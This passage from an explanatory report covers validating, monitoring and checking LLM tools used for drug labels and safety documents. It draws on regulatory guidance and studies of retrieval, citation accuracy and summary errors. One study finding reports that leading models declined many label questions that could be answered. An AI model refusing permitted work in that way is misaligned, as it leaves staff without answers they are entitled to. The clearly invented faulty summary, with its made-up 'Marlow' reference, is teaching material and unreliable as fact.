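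The calculation also assumes that the items are independent and resemble the live work. If 300 gaps all come from labels with the same table layout, the tool may miss every one because it can't read that layout. If it can read it, the test gives no evidence about other layouts. Each subgroup also needs its own count. With no misses among 12 gaps in scanned labels, the miss rate for scans could still be 22%. The PIC/S draft requires enough data for "adequate statistical confidence" in every subgroup but doesn't set a number, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

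### Running the same test again

Because an LLM's answers vary, a single run with no misses may be partly luck. Suppose that ten of the 300 gaps are difficult and the tool misses each of them in one run out of ten. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, in a single run and under 1% in every one of five runs. The average miss rate is only about 0.3%, so a claim that the tool misses under 1% of gaps would be true. But a specialist who checks one of those ten labels twice may get different answers, and the team couldn't tell from a single run which labels have this problem.

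The upper bound depends on the number of different gaps, so running the same 300 items five times doesn't count as testing 1,500 items. The repeats show how stable the answers are. To have a 95% chance of catching an item that fails one time in ten, the team would have to run it 29 times, which is practical for a few dozen of the hardest labels. For the full set, a handful of runs is more realistic, with the acceptance limits applied to each run rather than to the average.

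Engineers can make the output repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, though vendors don't always offer this. CIOMS cautions that a fixed seed doesn't reduce the underlying instability. The team should therefore also vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the request, the order of the labels, or whether the tool reads a label alone or in a batch of 60. It should report the share of items whose answer changes as a separate result, with its own limit.

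A company can also run the tool three times on each label in daily use and have a specialist review any label flagged at least once. If the runs fail independently, a gap that the tool misses 10% of the time would get past all three runs once in 1,000 checks. False alarms would increase, and the company would have to test the three-run procedure as a whole.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the system the team tested. Scilife, a vendor of quality-management software, describes a camera system that inspects vials reliably for a year. A routine supplier update then replaces the validated model, but the screens look the same. An LLM that a company uses over the internet can also change while its product name stays the same. The new model may be better on average and still miss a warning that the old one found. The 300 clean results from the old model are therefore no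 longer evidence about the tool that staff are using.

The contract should give the company a fixed model version, notice before the vendor withdraws it, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. One FDA example describes online project-management software that updates automatically. The vendor sends the device maker a summary of the changes and its own test results, and the maker assesses how they affect its use of the software, tests according to the risk and keeps a record. That software has no direct effect on patient safety, but for the label comparison, the team needs to test a new version before staff use it. If the vendor won't agree to the contract terms, the company can run a fixed model on its own servers or keep the tool for background reading.

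The model, the prompt, the search settings, the document conversion and the MedDRA version all affect the tool's output. Under the PIC/S draft, a company must assess every change to the model, the system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. It must also have a way to detect unauthorised changes. CIOMS mentions a simple technique in which staff run a set of inputs with known correct outputs after each change. The labelling team could also run 50 labels with known correct outputs every night, which would help it notice a change the vendor hadn't announced. If the answers shift by more than they normally do between runs, staff stop using the tool until someone finds out why.

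The amount of retesting can depend on the change:

| Change | Test before staff use the changed tool |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Full test set, repeated runs |
| New prompt, search setting or document conversion | Full test set, repeated runs |
| New language or label format | New subgroup with its own true items, plus the 50 known labels |
| New MedDRA version | Items that depend on changed terms, plus the 50 known labels |
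| New screen layout | The 50 known labels, with a written reason for not doing more |

The team should compare the old and new versions item by item, because the same number of misses can be more serious in one version than in the other. For example, both might miss three gaps, but the old version missed only minor wording differences, while the new one misses a liver warning. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because engineers gradually adapt the tool to its documents. Replacing part of the set every year slows this down.

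The company can decide in advance how to handle predictable changes. FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator have described a "predetermined change control plan" for medical devices that contain machine learning. It lists the planned changes, how each will be tested, and their benefits and risks. CIOMS suggests the same principles could work for safety systems.

### Checks in live use

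CIOMS suggests having people check a high proportion of outputs at first, then gradually fewer as evidence of good performance accumulates. Random samples are most useful when drawn from outputs that nobody would otherwise review, such as labels the tool passed or reports it classified as non-serious.

A tool can miss serious reports even when a sample of its output contains no mistakes. Suppose a tool calls 1,000 adverse event reports non-serious in one month, and a safety specialist reads 100 of them and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the 1,000, or 30 serious reports, could still be misclassified. If the tool correctly identified 100 serious reports that month, its recall could be as low as 100/130, or 77%. After a year of samples with no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate falls to 3/1,200, which is about two or three missed reports a month and a recall of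 at least 97%. But the company can only combine the months if the tool stayed the same, so the count restarts with every new model version. For high-risk uses, these samples are in addition to a full review.

The documents a tool processes can change even when the tool doesn't. A newly acquired company may send labels in an unfamiliar layout, or the share of scanned documents may double. The PIC/S draft calls for companies to monitor whether the input still falls within the range they tested, with a defined measure for any drift.

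The company should decide in advance when to switch the tool off and who has the authority to do it. For the liver warning, if the tool misses one label in live use, specialists could read every label it passes until they find the cause. The company could switch the tool off after a second miss within three months, or if nobody can explain a miss. CIOMS gives a similar example of a tool that fails to recognise some serious cases, where people would review every case it called non-serious until they understood the problem. CIOMS lists retiring the tool as the final option if the fixes don't work or cost too much.

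Switching off a tool doesn't stop the reporting deadlines, so the company needs enough trained people to do the work without it. These people also have to recheck the tool's outputs since it last passed a test, because a serious report that it misclassified two weeks ago may be due tomorrow.

### What the rules require

Device makers have a direct legal duty to validate this kind of software. Since 2 February 2026, FDA's quality rules for devices, 21 CFR Part 820, have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device quality systems. Subclauses 4.1.6, 7.5.6 and 7.6 of the standard require companies to validate, for its intended use, the software they use in production or in the quality system, with effort proportionate to the risk. FDA's software assurance guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, explains how to do this. It covers AI tools but not the software inside the device,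 and companies can use another method that meets the rules.

The guidance sorts software by process risk, which is high if a failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that endangers patients. FDA considers software high-risk if it produces instructions that users need to operate the device safely, or if it automatically tracks data essential to device safety. Software that only logs complaints is generally not high-risk. A device company could therefore need only light testing for an AI tool that files complaints, but much more for one that looks for injury trends in the same complaints.

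A later human check can lower the process risk rating. In one of FDA's examples, software orders and delivers materials to a production line. The process risk is intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but high if the software does the checking too. For the label tool, such a check helps only with the labels the tool flags.

Drug companies have no single equivalent for labelling and safety software. The draft Annex 22 covers manufacturing, but its rules on test data are the most detailed available, and a labelling team can use them too.

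| Point | FDA software assurance guidance | PIC/S draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Usually step-by-step tests for high process risk; freer testing for the rest | Approved test plan with limits set beforehand |
| Test data | No detailed rules | Representative, independent of development, with verified answers |
| Number of items | None given | "Adequate statistical confidence", no number |
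| After a change | Assess the effect and test according to risk | Assess every change and justify any decision not to retest |
| Records | Intended use, risk analysis, tests, problems found, conclusion, tester and date | The same kind of test record, plus the test data and its access log |

For safety teams, CIOMS notes that EU good pharmacovigilance practice treats case report handling, signal management and periodic safety reports as critical processes. CIOMS also separates general validation of a computer system from evaluation of the model inside it. General validation can show that logins work, that the audit trail records every change and that no case disappears between two databases. The company also needs to evaluate the model, because a system could pass all of those checks while its model classifies hepatic necrosis as non-serious.

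## Searching labels and tying each answer to its source

Testing shows how often a tool is right, but not whether a particular answer is right. To judge that, a safety physician needs to see which document the tool used and which passage the answer came from.

Label search is the simplest job people give these tools, and several others depend on it. Someone asks what a label contains, and the tool finds the text and writes an answer. EU regulators have EMA's Scientific Explorer for this, and FDA scientists built AskFDALabel, which answers questions from the FDALabel database. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested AskFDALabel's second version, which runs the open model Llama 3.1-70B on the agency's own hardware. Other evidence on labels is scarce. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and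 Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from 2026, found only five studies of LLMs on labels and similar regulatory texts.

The tool has to recognise which product a question is about, choose the right label and version, fetch the relevant sections and write the answer. The answer can be fluent even if the tool makes a mistake at any of these steps.

### Recognising the product

On 3 March the physician handling the Ohio case asks whether the tablet's US label mentions hepatic necrosis. The tool first has to match the name she typed to a product in its database.

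AskFDALabel uses the LLM to pick the drug name out of the question and list its synonyms. Ordinary software then searches the database for them. In a test with 2,141 US trade names, the LLM recognised 2,037, or 95%. For 189 of those, it supplied a different name for the same drug, such as "risedronate sodium" for the brand Atelvia.

The other 104 names are about one in 20. If a tool reports that it found no such product, the user can try another spelling. The danger is that a tool searches for the wrong name and answers about another drug. Wu and colleagues report an error with a product called KIT that was caused by its name. The database query in their supplement looks for names that match a pattern, so a search for "KIT" probably also returned products with "kit" somewhere in the name.

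A search for the correct drug name can still return the label for the wrong product. Experts had rated clotrimazole, an antifungal, as having some liver risk, but AskFDALabel rated it as having none because the newest clotrimazole label in the database was for a product applied to the skin. The printed query has no filter for how patients take the drug, or for the manufacturer. If the joint-pain company also sold a gel with the same active ingredient, its tool could retrieve the gel's label, which might well have no liver warning.

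A company knows its own products, so it can avoid most of this by letting the user pick the brand, form, strength and country from a list instead of typing them. For competitors' drugs, the tool can show the full product name, form and manufacturer above the answer and ask the user to confirm them.

### Choosing the label and version

The FDALabel database held 59,274 labels for prescription drugs and biological products in June 2026, and FDA updates it weekly. One ingredient can have many labels from different companies. AskFDALabel takes prescription labels if there are any and over-the-counter labels otherwise, then sorts the results from newest to oldest.

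The newest label is right for questions about what doctors should read today, but questions about a past decision often need the version in force at the time. Suppose the company adds hepatic necrosis to the US label on 3 August. In September a colleague asks the tool whether the Ohio case from March was expected. A tool that always uses the newest version finds hepatic necrosis listed and answers yes, although the event was unexpected in March and the 15-day deadline applied.

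The reverse error comes from old documents that nobody removed. A company's document store usually contains drafts, superseded versions and copies with tracked changes. Similarity search is poor at telling these apart. Two successive versions of a label may differ by one sentence, so most of their passages are identical and get the same similarity scores. The system then has no basis for ranking the current passage above the old one.

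Engineers can solve this by storing each label's country, approval status and effective date as separate fields and filtering on them before the tool ranks any text. Wu and colleagues fetched labels by database query for a related reason, because a query returns the exact record, while a similarity search may return something that only resembles it. Users should be able to enter the date their question refers to. If they leave it blank, the tool should show the date it assumed.

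Wu and colleagues started with 287 drugs that experts had rated for liver injury, but dropped 76 because they had left the market and their labels were no longer searchable in FDALabel. This matters for the safety team's question about similar drugs. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, left the US market in 2000 after cases of liver failure. A search of current labels would miss the label for a drug like that, along with any warning on it. If a search of current labels finds no warning, the team therefore needs to search withdrawn products separately.

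### Fetching the sections

For questions about liver injury, AskFDALabel reads the Boxed Warning, Warnings and Precautions, and Adverse Reactions sections. For heart damage it adds Overdosage, and for a full list of adverse events it reads the whole label. This suits the task because the experts' written criteria named the sections. The liver injury sections wouldn't answer every question about the liver, though, because the dose for patients with liver disease is usually under Dosage and Administration or Use in Specific Populations.

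Most tools rank short passages instead of fetching whole sections, and they often miss the right passage. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), a team that included FDA staff, split 700 US prescription labels into passages and generated over 17,000 questions about them. They tested how well three ranking methods found the passages that contained the answers. The best was BM25, an older method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. For questions that one section could answer, BM25 ranked 56% of the right passages first and 80% in the top ten, compared with 42% and 75% for a common method based on meaning.

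BM25 may have had an advantage, because an LLM wrote each question from the passage that answers it and probably reused some of the words. Questions from staff won't always use the label's words. A tool that runs both kinds of search and merges the results should miss less than either one alone, and the labelling team can check this with its own test questions.

Newer models can read an entire label at once, so a company might skip the ranking. Xiong and colleagues tried this with ten models, including GPT-5.2. When the answer was in one section, the models averaged about 53% correct with the full label and about 79% with only the passage containing the answer. When a question needed two sections, the average with the full label fell to 40%.

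These scores probably understate what the models can do, because some of the questions were faulty. An LLM filter had screened the questions, and people who checked its work agreed with about 80% of the items it had accepted. Both conditions used the same questions, so the faulty ones can't explain the drop in scores, which happened because extra text made the right passage harder to use.

The tool should search a small amount of text, and the user needs to know which text it searched. If the reply lists the sections the tool read, the user can see, for example, that it never opened the Drug Interactions section.

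### Writing the answer, or declining to

Even with the right text in the prompt, the model can leave things out. Wu and colleagues at first capped each reply at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per section. Some sections list hundreds of adverse events, and the cap cut those lists short. Raising it to 4,096 increased average recall only from 0.895 to 0.904, since few labels were affected. But a user who gets a truncated list cannot tell that it is incomplete unless the software reports that the reply hit the limit.

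The model can also replace a term with a similar one. Wu and colleagues scored the lists against the adverse events that human reviewers had marked in 476 label sections. Average recall was 0.825 if the terms had to match exactly and 0.939 if an LLM could accept terms with a similar meaning. In one example, the LLM accepted "injection site reaction" for "infusion-related reaction". An injection site reaction is local, such as soreness where the needle went in, while an infusion-related reaction often affects the whole body, with fever or a fall in blood pressure. For a safety physician deciding whether an event is expected, this is the same kind of mistake as matching "hepatic necrosis" to "raised liver enzymes", so the exact-match score is more relevant.

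Sometimes a tool should reply that it found no answer. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to rate the liver risk of 47 drugs. Each model answered once from memory and once from a set of PubMed abstracts, the second time with an instruction to abstain if the abstracts contained no direct evidence. The abstracts contained no direct evidence for 38 of the drugs. From memory, the models abstained on only 5% to 33% of these 38 drugs, depending on the model. With the abstracts and the instruction, every model abstained on all 38.

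The prompt gave the number of relevant abstracts, so the models were following a rule and didn't have to notice that evidence was missing. The researchers then searched PubMed again and found direct evidence for five of the 38 drugs. Their first search had found evidence for only 9 of the 14 drugs now known to have it, or 64%. For the other five, the models followed the rule correctly but gave the user the wrong impression.

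When a label tool finds no match, its reply should name the sections and label version it searched, as in "I found no mention of hepatic necrosis in sections 5 and 6 of the version dated 18 September 2025." The physician can then check the search and extend it. The tool should not reply "The label does not mention hepatic necrosis," because the search did not establish that.

Models can also decline to answer too often. In the FDARxBench test, the leading commercial models recognised about 99% of the unanswerable questions but declined many that could be answered from the label. This wastes time and may push staff towards a general chatbot that always replies.

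### How AskFDALabel reached 0.978

AskFDALabel's best-known result is its F1 score of 0.978 for liver injury. The researchers dropped the unsearchable labels, which left 211 drugs. Experts had earlier classed 154 of them as having some liver risk and 57 as having none. AskFDALabel agreed on 153 of the 154 and 44 of the 57.

The 14 disagreements were therefore 13 apparent false positives and one miss, clotrimazole. F1 can be written with these counts as

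F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of liver-toxic drugs the tool found, FP the number it wrongly flagged and FN the number it missed. This gives 306/320, or 0.956.

Wu and colleagues then read the labels behind the disagreements. For seven of the 13 false positives, the label did contain liver-related terms. Four of those labels had changed since the experts read them. For example, deferoxamine's label had no liver information in 2008 but gained some in 2010, ketamine's gained a subsection on liver injury in 2021, and metronidazole's gained liver information in 2024. The other three of the seven labels contained phrases such as "alkaline phosphatase increased". The published score treats all seven as correct.

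| Count | Found | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Correctly cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison with the experts | 153 | 13 | 1 | 44 | 0.956 |
| Published score | 153 | 6 | 1 | 51 | 0.978 |
| Seven drugs moved to liver-toxic | 160 | 6 | 1 | 44 | 0.979 |

The published precision, accuracy and specificity match the middle row, which counts the seven drugs as correctly cleared. That is odd, because the tool had flagged them and the recheck found the flags were correct. The last row is more logical, and it barely changes F1, but specificity (the share of non-toxic drugs that the tool correctly cleared) falls from the published 0.895 to 0.88.

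A bigger weakness is that the researchers report rechecking only the 14 disagreements, so the corrections could only raise the score. If a drug in the "no risk" group has gained a liver warning since the experts read its label, and the tool missed it, the comparison counts the miss as correct. Both 0.956 and 0.978 are therefore estimates of agreement with the experts' older classifications, and 0.978 includes corrections only to cases where the tool disagreed with them.

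The high recall is encouraging, but with one miss in 154, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. On heart damage, where the researchers describe no such recheck, the tool missed 49 of 829 drugs, or 6%. These results also come from a question with fixed criteria and known sections, so they are weak evidence about performance on the free-form questions that staff type into a search box.

Wu and colleagues could explain the four label changes because they had dated copies of the old versions and AskFDALabel shows which label it used and which terms it found. A company's own tool should make it possible to trace every answer in the same way.

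### A complete source link

Many tools cite a source only by its title, which is not enough for a label because its text can change while the title stays the same. A complete source link includes the document identifier, version date, section, exact passage and retrieval time.

Take the physician's question of 3 March. The tool answers that the US label lists raised liver enzymes, and it attaches this link (the details are invented):

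| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | US prescribing information, 100 mg tablet, set ID ending 4f2a, version 7 | She may be reading the label of another product or country |
| Version date | 18 September 2025 | She can't tell whether the text applied on 2 March |
| Section | 6.1, Clinical Trials Experience | She has to search the whole label |
| Exact passage | "Raised liver enzymes occurred in 2% of patients." | She can't see what the tool relied on |
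| Retrieval time | 3 March 2026, 14:05 UTC | Nobody can tell later which versions the tool could have found |

A US electronic label keeps the same code, called a set ID, from one version to the next. A link with only the set ID opens whichever version is current when someone clicks it, so the link needs the version as well. The version date identifies which label the tool used, and the retrieval time records when the tool fetched it. If the company had loaded a new label into its system at 15:00, a retrieval time earlier that day would explain why the tool used the old one.

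Each answer should link to a copy of the source that the company has stored, with the supporting passage highlighted, because the text on a public web page may change.

This link supports only half of what the physician needs to know. She also needs to know that the label doesn't list hepatic necrosis, and no passage can prove that. For a negative statement, the tool should record which label version, sections and terms it searched. If she sees that it searched for "hepatic necrosis" and "liver necrosis" but not "hepatic failure", she can run that search herself. Because the label is a single document, she can also read the two or three relevant sections, which is safer when the answer sets a legal deadline.

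### What software can check

Software can check whether the quoted passage occurs word for word in the stored version by searching version 7 for the text in the "exact passage" field. The search should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, because converting a PDF changes these, but not differences in numbers, units or small words. Deleting two characters turns "0.5 mg" into "5 mg", and deleting "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If the passage isn't there, the tool should withhold the answer or mark it as unsupported. The check takes a fraction of a second, so it can run on every citation.

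Checking that a quotation appears in the stored label doesn't show whether the passage supports the statement. Suppose the tool answers that the US label lists hepatic necrosis, and quotes "Hepatic necrosis has been reported". The full sentence in the label is "Hepatic necrosis has been reported with other medicines of this class", so the quotation passes the check even though the statement is wrong. Requiring the tool to quote whole sentences would catch this error, but not one where the limiting words are in the heading above or in a footnote.

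A person has to make this second check. She reads the passage with some of the surrounding text and asks whether it is about the same product, event, severity, dose and patients as the statement. She also needs to ask whether the source suits her purpose. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an analysis of AI health information, Peng and Feng (2026) treat this as a separate question from whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. For example, a passage from the German label may fully support the statement that the label lists hepatic necrosis, but it does not help with a US deadline.

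In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) checked both whether models quoted a source accurately and whether the quotations supported their answers. They gave three models the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both. The models had to copy a supporting quotation from the abstract, and could abstain. Software found a word-for-word match in 83% to 91% of runs, depending on the model. Some of the remaining runs were probably abstentions. When another LLM judged whether the quotations supported the answers, only 48% to 79% passed.

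The models' answers were still mostly correct, so many poor quotations came with correct answers. A reviewer can't tell which answers are correct without reading the source, and an answer she can't verify has little value in a safety file even if it is true. When the researchers kept only answers with a supporting quotation, accuracy rose and the number of answers fell. A company could use the same filter and send the rejected answers to a person.

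### How often citations fail

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, had already found the same gap in medical answers. It tested whether the sources that LLMs cited supported each statement. Peng and Feng report its main finding that a valid link didn't ensure that the sources fully supported the answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before replying.

Newer models have improved the appearance of citations more than their accuracy. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web. Among the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The cited page supported the claim in 39% of cases for the weakest commercial model, GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for the best, Claude Opus 4.5. If errors were independent, an answer with five cited claims, each with a 77% chance of support,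 would have all five supported 27% of the time (0.77⁵).

More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 use its search tools twice, 79% of its cited claims passed, compared with 17% when they allowed 150 uses. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

These figures don't transfer directly to a label tool, because the models were searching the open web, an LLM judged their claims, and a claim failed if the judge was uncertain. A tool that answers from one approved label has an easier task, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how much easier. The study examined three research systems in which several LLM components pass text to one another, and checked each component's sentences against the text it had received. Components that handled one document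 at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while one that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The LLM checker agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 15% and 62% is large.

Some of these mistakes were invented claims. In others, the sentence was true to the text but had lost its citation, or one of the two it needed, along the way. The researchers got better citations when they gave the component that writes the final report the original passages instead of another component's notes, and told it not to use anything without a citation. Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, rose by only about five percentage points.

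When a safety scientist wants to know which of 60 labels mention liver failure, the tool should check each label separately and save any relevant passage, rather than write one answer from all 60 at once. Ordinary software can then assemble the results into a table with one row and one source link per label, so no model rewrites the passages.

For questions about labels, Xiong and colleagues compared the passages that models cited with the ones the question came from. On single-section questions, the best model reached an F1 of only 0.53. This score understates real performance by an unknown amount, because US labels often repeat a fact in several sections and a citation to a different correct passage counted as an error. Before relying on its tool, a company would have to measure citation accuracy on its own labels, with people judging whether each cited passage supports its statement.

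### What the link is worth

The most immediate benefit of linking each answer to its source passage is speed. When one click opens the passage in its section of the label, the physician can check a sentence in well under a minute. With only the title of a 40-page label, the same check may take ten minutes, and on a busy day she will skip it.

When a single link follows a paragraph with four claims, the reviewer has to work out which of them it supports. In a small user study described in *eTracer* (2026), people who checked answers through ordinary citations found the work slow, and their accuracy suffered. The paper proposes linking each fact to its evidence. On a drug label, "severe liver injury, usually within eight weeks, mostly in women" would need a link for each of its three facts, even if all three lead to the same section.

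Dates in the link help readers spot outdated sources. If a briefing document for the safety committee cites a competitor's label from 2019, readers can see that it is old and ask for the current one. When a new version of a label arrives, software can also find every stored answer that relied on the old version and notify the people who used those answers. Peng and Feng argue for this kind of record because correcting an answer doesn't correct the copies that people have already pasted into other documents.

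The link also lets an inspector reconstruct a decision. Suppose a second case of hepatic necrosis arrives on 10 August, a week after the company changed its US label, and goes into the periodic report. Two years later an inspector asks why the company didn't send the case within 15 days. By then the label has changed twice more, and the physician has left the company. The file contains a link to section 5.1 of the version dated 3 August, with the sentence that lists hepatic necrosis and a retrieval time of 11 August. The inspector can read what the physician read and judge whether she was right. The chat transcript alone wouldn't be enough, because rerunning the question would search the current labels and might produce different wording. The link needs to be in the case record, with the reviewer's name and decision beside it in the audit trail.

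However, Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is laborious, the mere presence of citations may lead people to stop doing it, although nobody has yet tested their model. Onweller and colleagues worry that links that always work and always lead to a relevant page may give readers a false sense of trust. A company that adds source links should therefore use software logs to find out whether staff open them. If a reviewer approves 30 answers in an hour and opens two links, the links have made her checking look better without improving it.

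## Summarising labels and safety documents

A summary of a 40-page label may contain 50 claims, while a search answer usually contains one or two, which a reviewer can check by opening the links. A summary also has to leave out most of the label to be useful, so not every omission is an error.

### Checking one claim at a time

The following procedure breaks the review into small questions that have definite answers:

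1. Fix the set of sources, with the identifier and version of each document.
2. List the items the summary must contain.
3. Draft the summary from those sources only.
4. Split the draft into single claims.
5. Check each claim against the passage it came from.
6. Look for each item on the list in the summary.

Once the set of sources is closed, the reviewer knows which documents to compare the summary with. Any reference to a document outside the set is then an error, even if that document exists. If a tenth liver report arrives while the tool is summarising nine, the team should reopen the set and record the change.

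The person who writes the list should know what decision the summary is for, and should finish the list before she sees the draft, because the draft will influence her idea of what matters. Part of the list can be standard for each type of document. For a US label, the standard part might include the boxed warning, every contraindication, the monitoring advice and the dose limits for patients with kidney or liver disease. She then reads the source and adds anything unusual. This takes time, but a list for one version of the core data sheet can be used for every later summary of that version.

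A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. "Measure liver enzymes before treatment and every 4 weeks for the first 6 months" contains two claims, one about the first test and one about the later ones. A condition has to stay with the claim it limits, so "in patients with renal impairment" can't become a separate entry. An LLM can split a draft into claims if someone confirms that the claims cover every sentence.

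The reviewer gives each claim one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not found. A contradicted claim is usually quick to settle because she can find the passage and see that it differs. A "not found" verdict takes longer because she has to search all the sources before she can be sure.

If a reviewer sends the draft back to the tool for corrections, ordinary software should compare the two versions, because a model asked to fix one sentence may rewrite others, and those need checking again.

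### A warnings paragraph and its faulty summary

In this invented example, the core data sheet covers the joint-pain tablets and a gel with the same active ingredient. A labelling specialist asks a tool to summarise the warnings for the tablets from this paragraph:

> Severe liver injury, including hepatic necrosis, has occurred in patients taking the tablets. Measure liver enzymes before treatment and every 4 weeks for the first 6 months. Do not give the tablets to patients with active liver disease. In patients with renal impairment, the maximum dose of the tablets is 100 mg a day. Serious stomach bleeding occurred in 2 in 1,000 patients who took the tablets in clinical trials. The gel can cause skin blistering.

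The tool returns this summary:

> Severe liver injury, including hepatic necrosis, has occurred in patients taking the tablets. Doctors should measure liver enzymes before treatment and every 4 weeks for the first 6 months. The maximum dose is 100 mg a day. Serious stomach bleeding occurred in 2% of patients in clinical trials, and the tablets can also cause skin blistering. A 2024 review by Marlow describes the same liver risk.

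The summary contains eight claims:

| Claim | What the source contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severe liver injury has occurred with the tablets | The same | Supported |
| Hepatic necrosis has occurred with the tablets | The same | Supported |
| Measure liver enzymes before treatment | The same | Supported |
| Repeat every 4 weeks for the first 6 months | The same | Supported |
| The maximum dose is 100 mg a day | This limit only for patients with renal impairment | Lost qualifier |
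| Stomach bleeding occurred in 2% of patients | 2 in 1,000, which is 0.2% | Changed frequency |
| The tablets can cause skin blistering | This reaction only for the gel | Two products merged |
| A 2024 review by Marlow describes the liver risk | No such document in the set | Invented reference |

The fifth error isn't in the table because it is an omission. The tool's summary leaves out the contraindication in patients with active liver disease.

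Two measures describe the result. The support rate is the share of claims that the sources support:

support rate = supported claims / all claims = 4/8 = 0.50

Coverage is the share of required items that are present. The specialist's list for the tablets has five: liver injury, liver tests, the contraindication, the dose limit in renal impairment and the frequency of stomach bleeding. An item should count only if it appears with its conditions and numbers intact. Only liver injury and the liver tests pass:

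coverage = required items present / all required items = 2/5 = 0.40

If a reviewer counted every item that the summary mentions in some form, coverage would be 4/5, or 0.80. The team has to choose one counting rule before the test and keep to it. The strict rule counts the lost qualifier in both measures, which seems right for safety work because a doctor who reads the summary doesn't learn the renal limit, even though the number 100 is there.

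Reviewers need both measures. If the specialist corrects the dose and frequency and deletes the last two claims, the support rate rises to 6/6, but the contraindication is still missing. Padding also raises the support rate: eight more true statements about the tablets' colour and storage would take it from 4/8 to 12/16 (0.75) with the same four errors. Teams should report the number of unsupported claims as well as the rate. Coverage gives every item equal weight, so the list should mark items, such as contraindications, that a summary must include to pass, whatever its score.

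Software can catch some of these errors. It can flag "2%" because the figure isn't in the source, and "Marlow" because the name isn't in the set of documents. It won't catch the dose error, because the summary's sentence appears word for word in the source after the comma. Searching for the reaction won't catch the blistering error either, because the reaction is in the same paragraph. A person has to find those two errors by reading whole sentences, and the omission by using the list.

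The reviewer should also read the corrected summary once from start to finish. It could mislead even if every claim in it is supported, for instance by putting skin reactions first and hepatic necrosis in the last line.

### How often LLM summaries go wrong

Most of the measurements come from hospital records. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) counted errors in 100 discharge summaries from each of several open models. Phi3 produced 150 statements that the source didn't support and 111 that contradicted it, or about 2.6 errors per summary. DeepSeekv2 produced 46 unsupported and 102 contradictory statements, or about 1.5 per summary. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. The type of error also affects review, because a reviewer could check most of DeepSeekv2's errors against a specific passage in the source, while many of Phi3's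 had no such passage.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reported a much better result. Two clinicians compared 104 summaries with their source patient records and found 97 accurate, or 93%. This is a share of whole summaries, so it isn't comparable with a count of errors or with the support rate. The exceptions mostly involved rare illnesses and the order of events. That is discouraging for drug safety, where hepatic necrosis is rare and the time from first dose to injury is often the main evidence.

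Error rates also depend on what people count as an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites earlier work that found hallucination rates of 15% to 35% in clinical notes, depending on the model and the task. It objects that such studies typically counted any statement missing from the source as a hallucination, even a reasonable medical inference. For example, if the source mentions insulin but not diabetes and the summary lists diabetes, this method counts a hallucination, although most doctors would infer diabetes too.

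Counting a tool's plausible inferences as errors may be too strict for a doctor's own notes, but it is right for a safety summary. For example, a tool might read that a patient's liver enzymes fell after she stopped taking a tablet, and write that the tablet caused the injury. Many physicians might agree, but that judgement belongs to the company's safety physician, and the committee needs to know that the physician made it. The tool can offer an inference if it labels it as one and keeps it separate from the facts.

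Omissions seem to be very common. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that compares a summary with the patient's record and ranks what may be missing. Two clinicians reviewed its ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of 25 LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the 25, both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission, and the average was 2.84 per summary. The true number could be higher, because they reviewed only ten suggestions per summary.

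The two clinicians also often disagreed. At least one accepted 141 of the 250 suggestions, but both accepted only 71. A second system, which used GPT-5-mini as the judge, had only 17 of its 250 suggestions accepted by both. The two systems performed about equally on their top suggestion, so the gap came from the rest of the list. A team that asks a general LLM "what is missing?" may get one useful answer followed by many poor ones.

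*CARE* (2026) found similar disagreement. It tests a software layer that flags doubtful sentences in medical summaries, with thresholds set on examples whose errors the researchers already knew. On 46 documents that clinicians had annotated, it flagged 81% to 100% of the sentences the clinicians considered hallucinated. The researchers had also used most of these documents to set the thresholds, so the figures may be too high. For omissions on one dataset, the software's error score was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, for the same summaries.

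The clinicians in both studies judged after the fact whether a missing detail mattered. Two safety physicians would probably disagree in the same way about the nine liver reports. If they write the list of required items together before the tool drafts anything, they have to settle the disagreement first, and the final check is then a matter of comparing the draft with the list.

None of this gives a rate for labels. A label is shorter than many patient records and has a fixed order of sections, which should help, but it also packs more conditions and numbers into each sentence. A company would have to measure support and coverage on its own documents.

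### Summarising a large document store

The same problems grow when there are hundreds of thousands of sources. One member organisation of the CIOMS working group built a tool for a collection of that size, containing clinical study reports, regulatory dossiers, old safety analyses, signal assessments and scientific literature. Staff type a question, the system retrieves passages, and a privately hosted model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series writes the answer. When someone asked about "EMA expedited reporting", the tool returned tables of the requirements with references to the source documents.

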